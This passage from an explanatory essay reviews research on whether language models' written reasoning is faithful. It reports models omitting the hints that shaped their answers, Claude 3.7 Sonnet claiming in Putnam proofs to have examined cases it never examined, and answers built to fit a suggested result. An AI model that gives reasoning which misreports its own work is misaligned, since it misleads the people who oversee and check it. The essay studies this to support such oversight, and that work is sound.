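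*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

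A rough keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young reports that three methods of deciding what counts as an acknowledgment gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

A missing hint shows that the reasoning is incomplete, but it is less clear whether the remaining parts are also unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. When reasoning fails the hint test, the paper applies a second test that replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the chain, even though the chain omitted the hint.

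I think both tests correctly measure different things. Someone who sees an answer in the margin and then checks it by working through the problem may describe the working accurately but leave out what made them favour that answer.

### Illogical jumps in right answers

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. They gave six models 215 Putnam competition problems whose answers are hard to guess, and kept only the solutions with right answers. They used a language model to flag steps that were clearly illogical, mattered to the answer, and were never acknowledged as illogical. One of the researchers then reviewed every flagged solution.

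One problem is to find all positive integers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The only such n is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that n = 1 works and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but its solution contains no such examination.

A real proof is short. For n ≥ 3, the equation forces a, b and c all to be even, so halving them gives a smaller solution, which can be halved again. Positive integers can't shrink forever, so no solution exists. For n = 2, the same argument works with division by 3.

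The review confirmed jumps like this in 13 of Claude's 69 right answers (19%). With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length first, Claude made them in 5 of 114 (4%). DeepSeek R1 made them in 2 of 172. Arcuschin and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds.

In a separate conversation, Claude marked 17 of the 21 confirmed bad steps as clearly illogical, but only about 7% of the other steps. Simple ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain the bad steps, though recognising an error on request doesn't mean that Claude had noticed it while writing.

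The most useful figures come from a small follow-up in which the researchers had Claude try the 13 problems twice more. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained an illogical jump, and only 5 of those had the right answer. Of the 9 without a jump, 8 were right. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that Claude's answers did depend on the quality of its reasoning. If so, a jump may record a guess fairly accurately, and the false part is the claim to have examined every case.

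The same paper describes a test with simple factual comparisons. A model that answers "no" to both "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" must be wrong once. The researchers looked for models that did this systematically while giving a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did so on 13.5% of 4,834 question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did so on two pairs.

### What a gap says about faithfulness

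These tests need access to the model or many repeated runs. Readers often have only two scores, one for answers and one for proofs. A rough calculation shows how much readers can learn from them.

In the earlier cases, FaiRR gets its verdict from its derivation, and it was still right about 35% of the time when its proof failed at depth five. The All-At-Once ProofWriter gives its verdict first, and it was right 98.5% of the time when its proof failed. If an unknown system resembles one of these two, a single right answer with a failed proof is weak evidence that it works like ProofWriter, since that result is 98.5/35, or 2.8, times as likely from ProofWriter as from FaiRR. Ten such results in a row are about 30,000 times as likely, if the problems are independent.

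A large, systematic gap is therefore good evidence that the answers come from something other than the proofs. But the calculation depends on how the proofs fail. The Iterative ProofWriter also takes its answers from its proofs, but its failures were probably mostly wrong citations. If we use its figure of 91% instead of FaiRR's, ten right answers in a row are only about twice as likely from the All-At-Once version as from the Iterative one. The argument from unequal drops had the same weakness. Before treating a gap as evidence, a reader should check whether the failed proofs contain errors that ought to have changed the answer.

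A gap between entailment accuracy and proof accuracy also doesn't show whether the other source of the model's answers is a shortcut or a sound method that the model never writes down, as in Claude's addition.

A single invalid step is even harder to interpret. Suppose a model writes "3 × 12 = 30". If its next line is "36 − 6 = 30", it evidently had the right product and wrote it down wrong. If it goes on to divide 30 by 5, it probably used the wrong product in its computation, and the text may be a faithful report of bad reasoning.

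A valid proof provides almost no evidence about faithfulness in this calculation, because both kinds of system nearly always give the right answer when the proof is correct. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is an example, since the explanation is valid but describes a different computation from the one Claude performed. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In one, the steps have no real connection to the question or the answer, which a careful grader may notice. In the other, post hoc rationalization, the steps can all be valid. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using written reasoning more to discount unreliable answers than to certify good ones.

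### Problems too hard to solve without writing

Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, so this example may be a poor guide to harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues and Sydney Von Arx, who argued in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A network does a fixed amount of computation on each token, so to solve a hard enough problem, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the computation.

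Lanham and colleagues' addition experiments support this. They gave models of several sizes sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and compared the answers with and without written reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer more often on harder sums and in smaller models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which plants errors in chains of thought, also reports that task difficulty affects how much the text matters. In Yu and colleagues' study of answer rewards, written reasoning became more important on geometry problems but faded on puzzles the model could answer directly.

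Difficulty alone doesn't make the written steps matter, however. Claude couldn't compute the cosine of 23,423 with or without written steps, and it produced a number to fit the suggested answer. The argument applies best to problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps, and even there the evidence is mixed. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's activation test, the written steps of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, mattered about equally however many steps the problem had. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, they drove the answer 68% of the time on two-step problems and only 30% on six-step ones.

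A model may also need only part of the text it writes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) showing that models can keep writing long after they have reached an answer. The early part of such a chain may be real working, while the rest only looks like reasoning. Text unrelated to the problem can also raise accuracy, as the swapped maze traces did.
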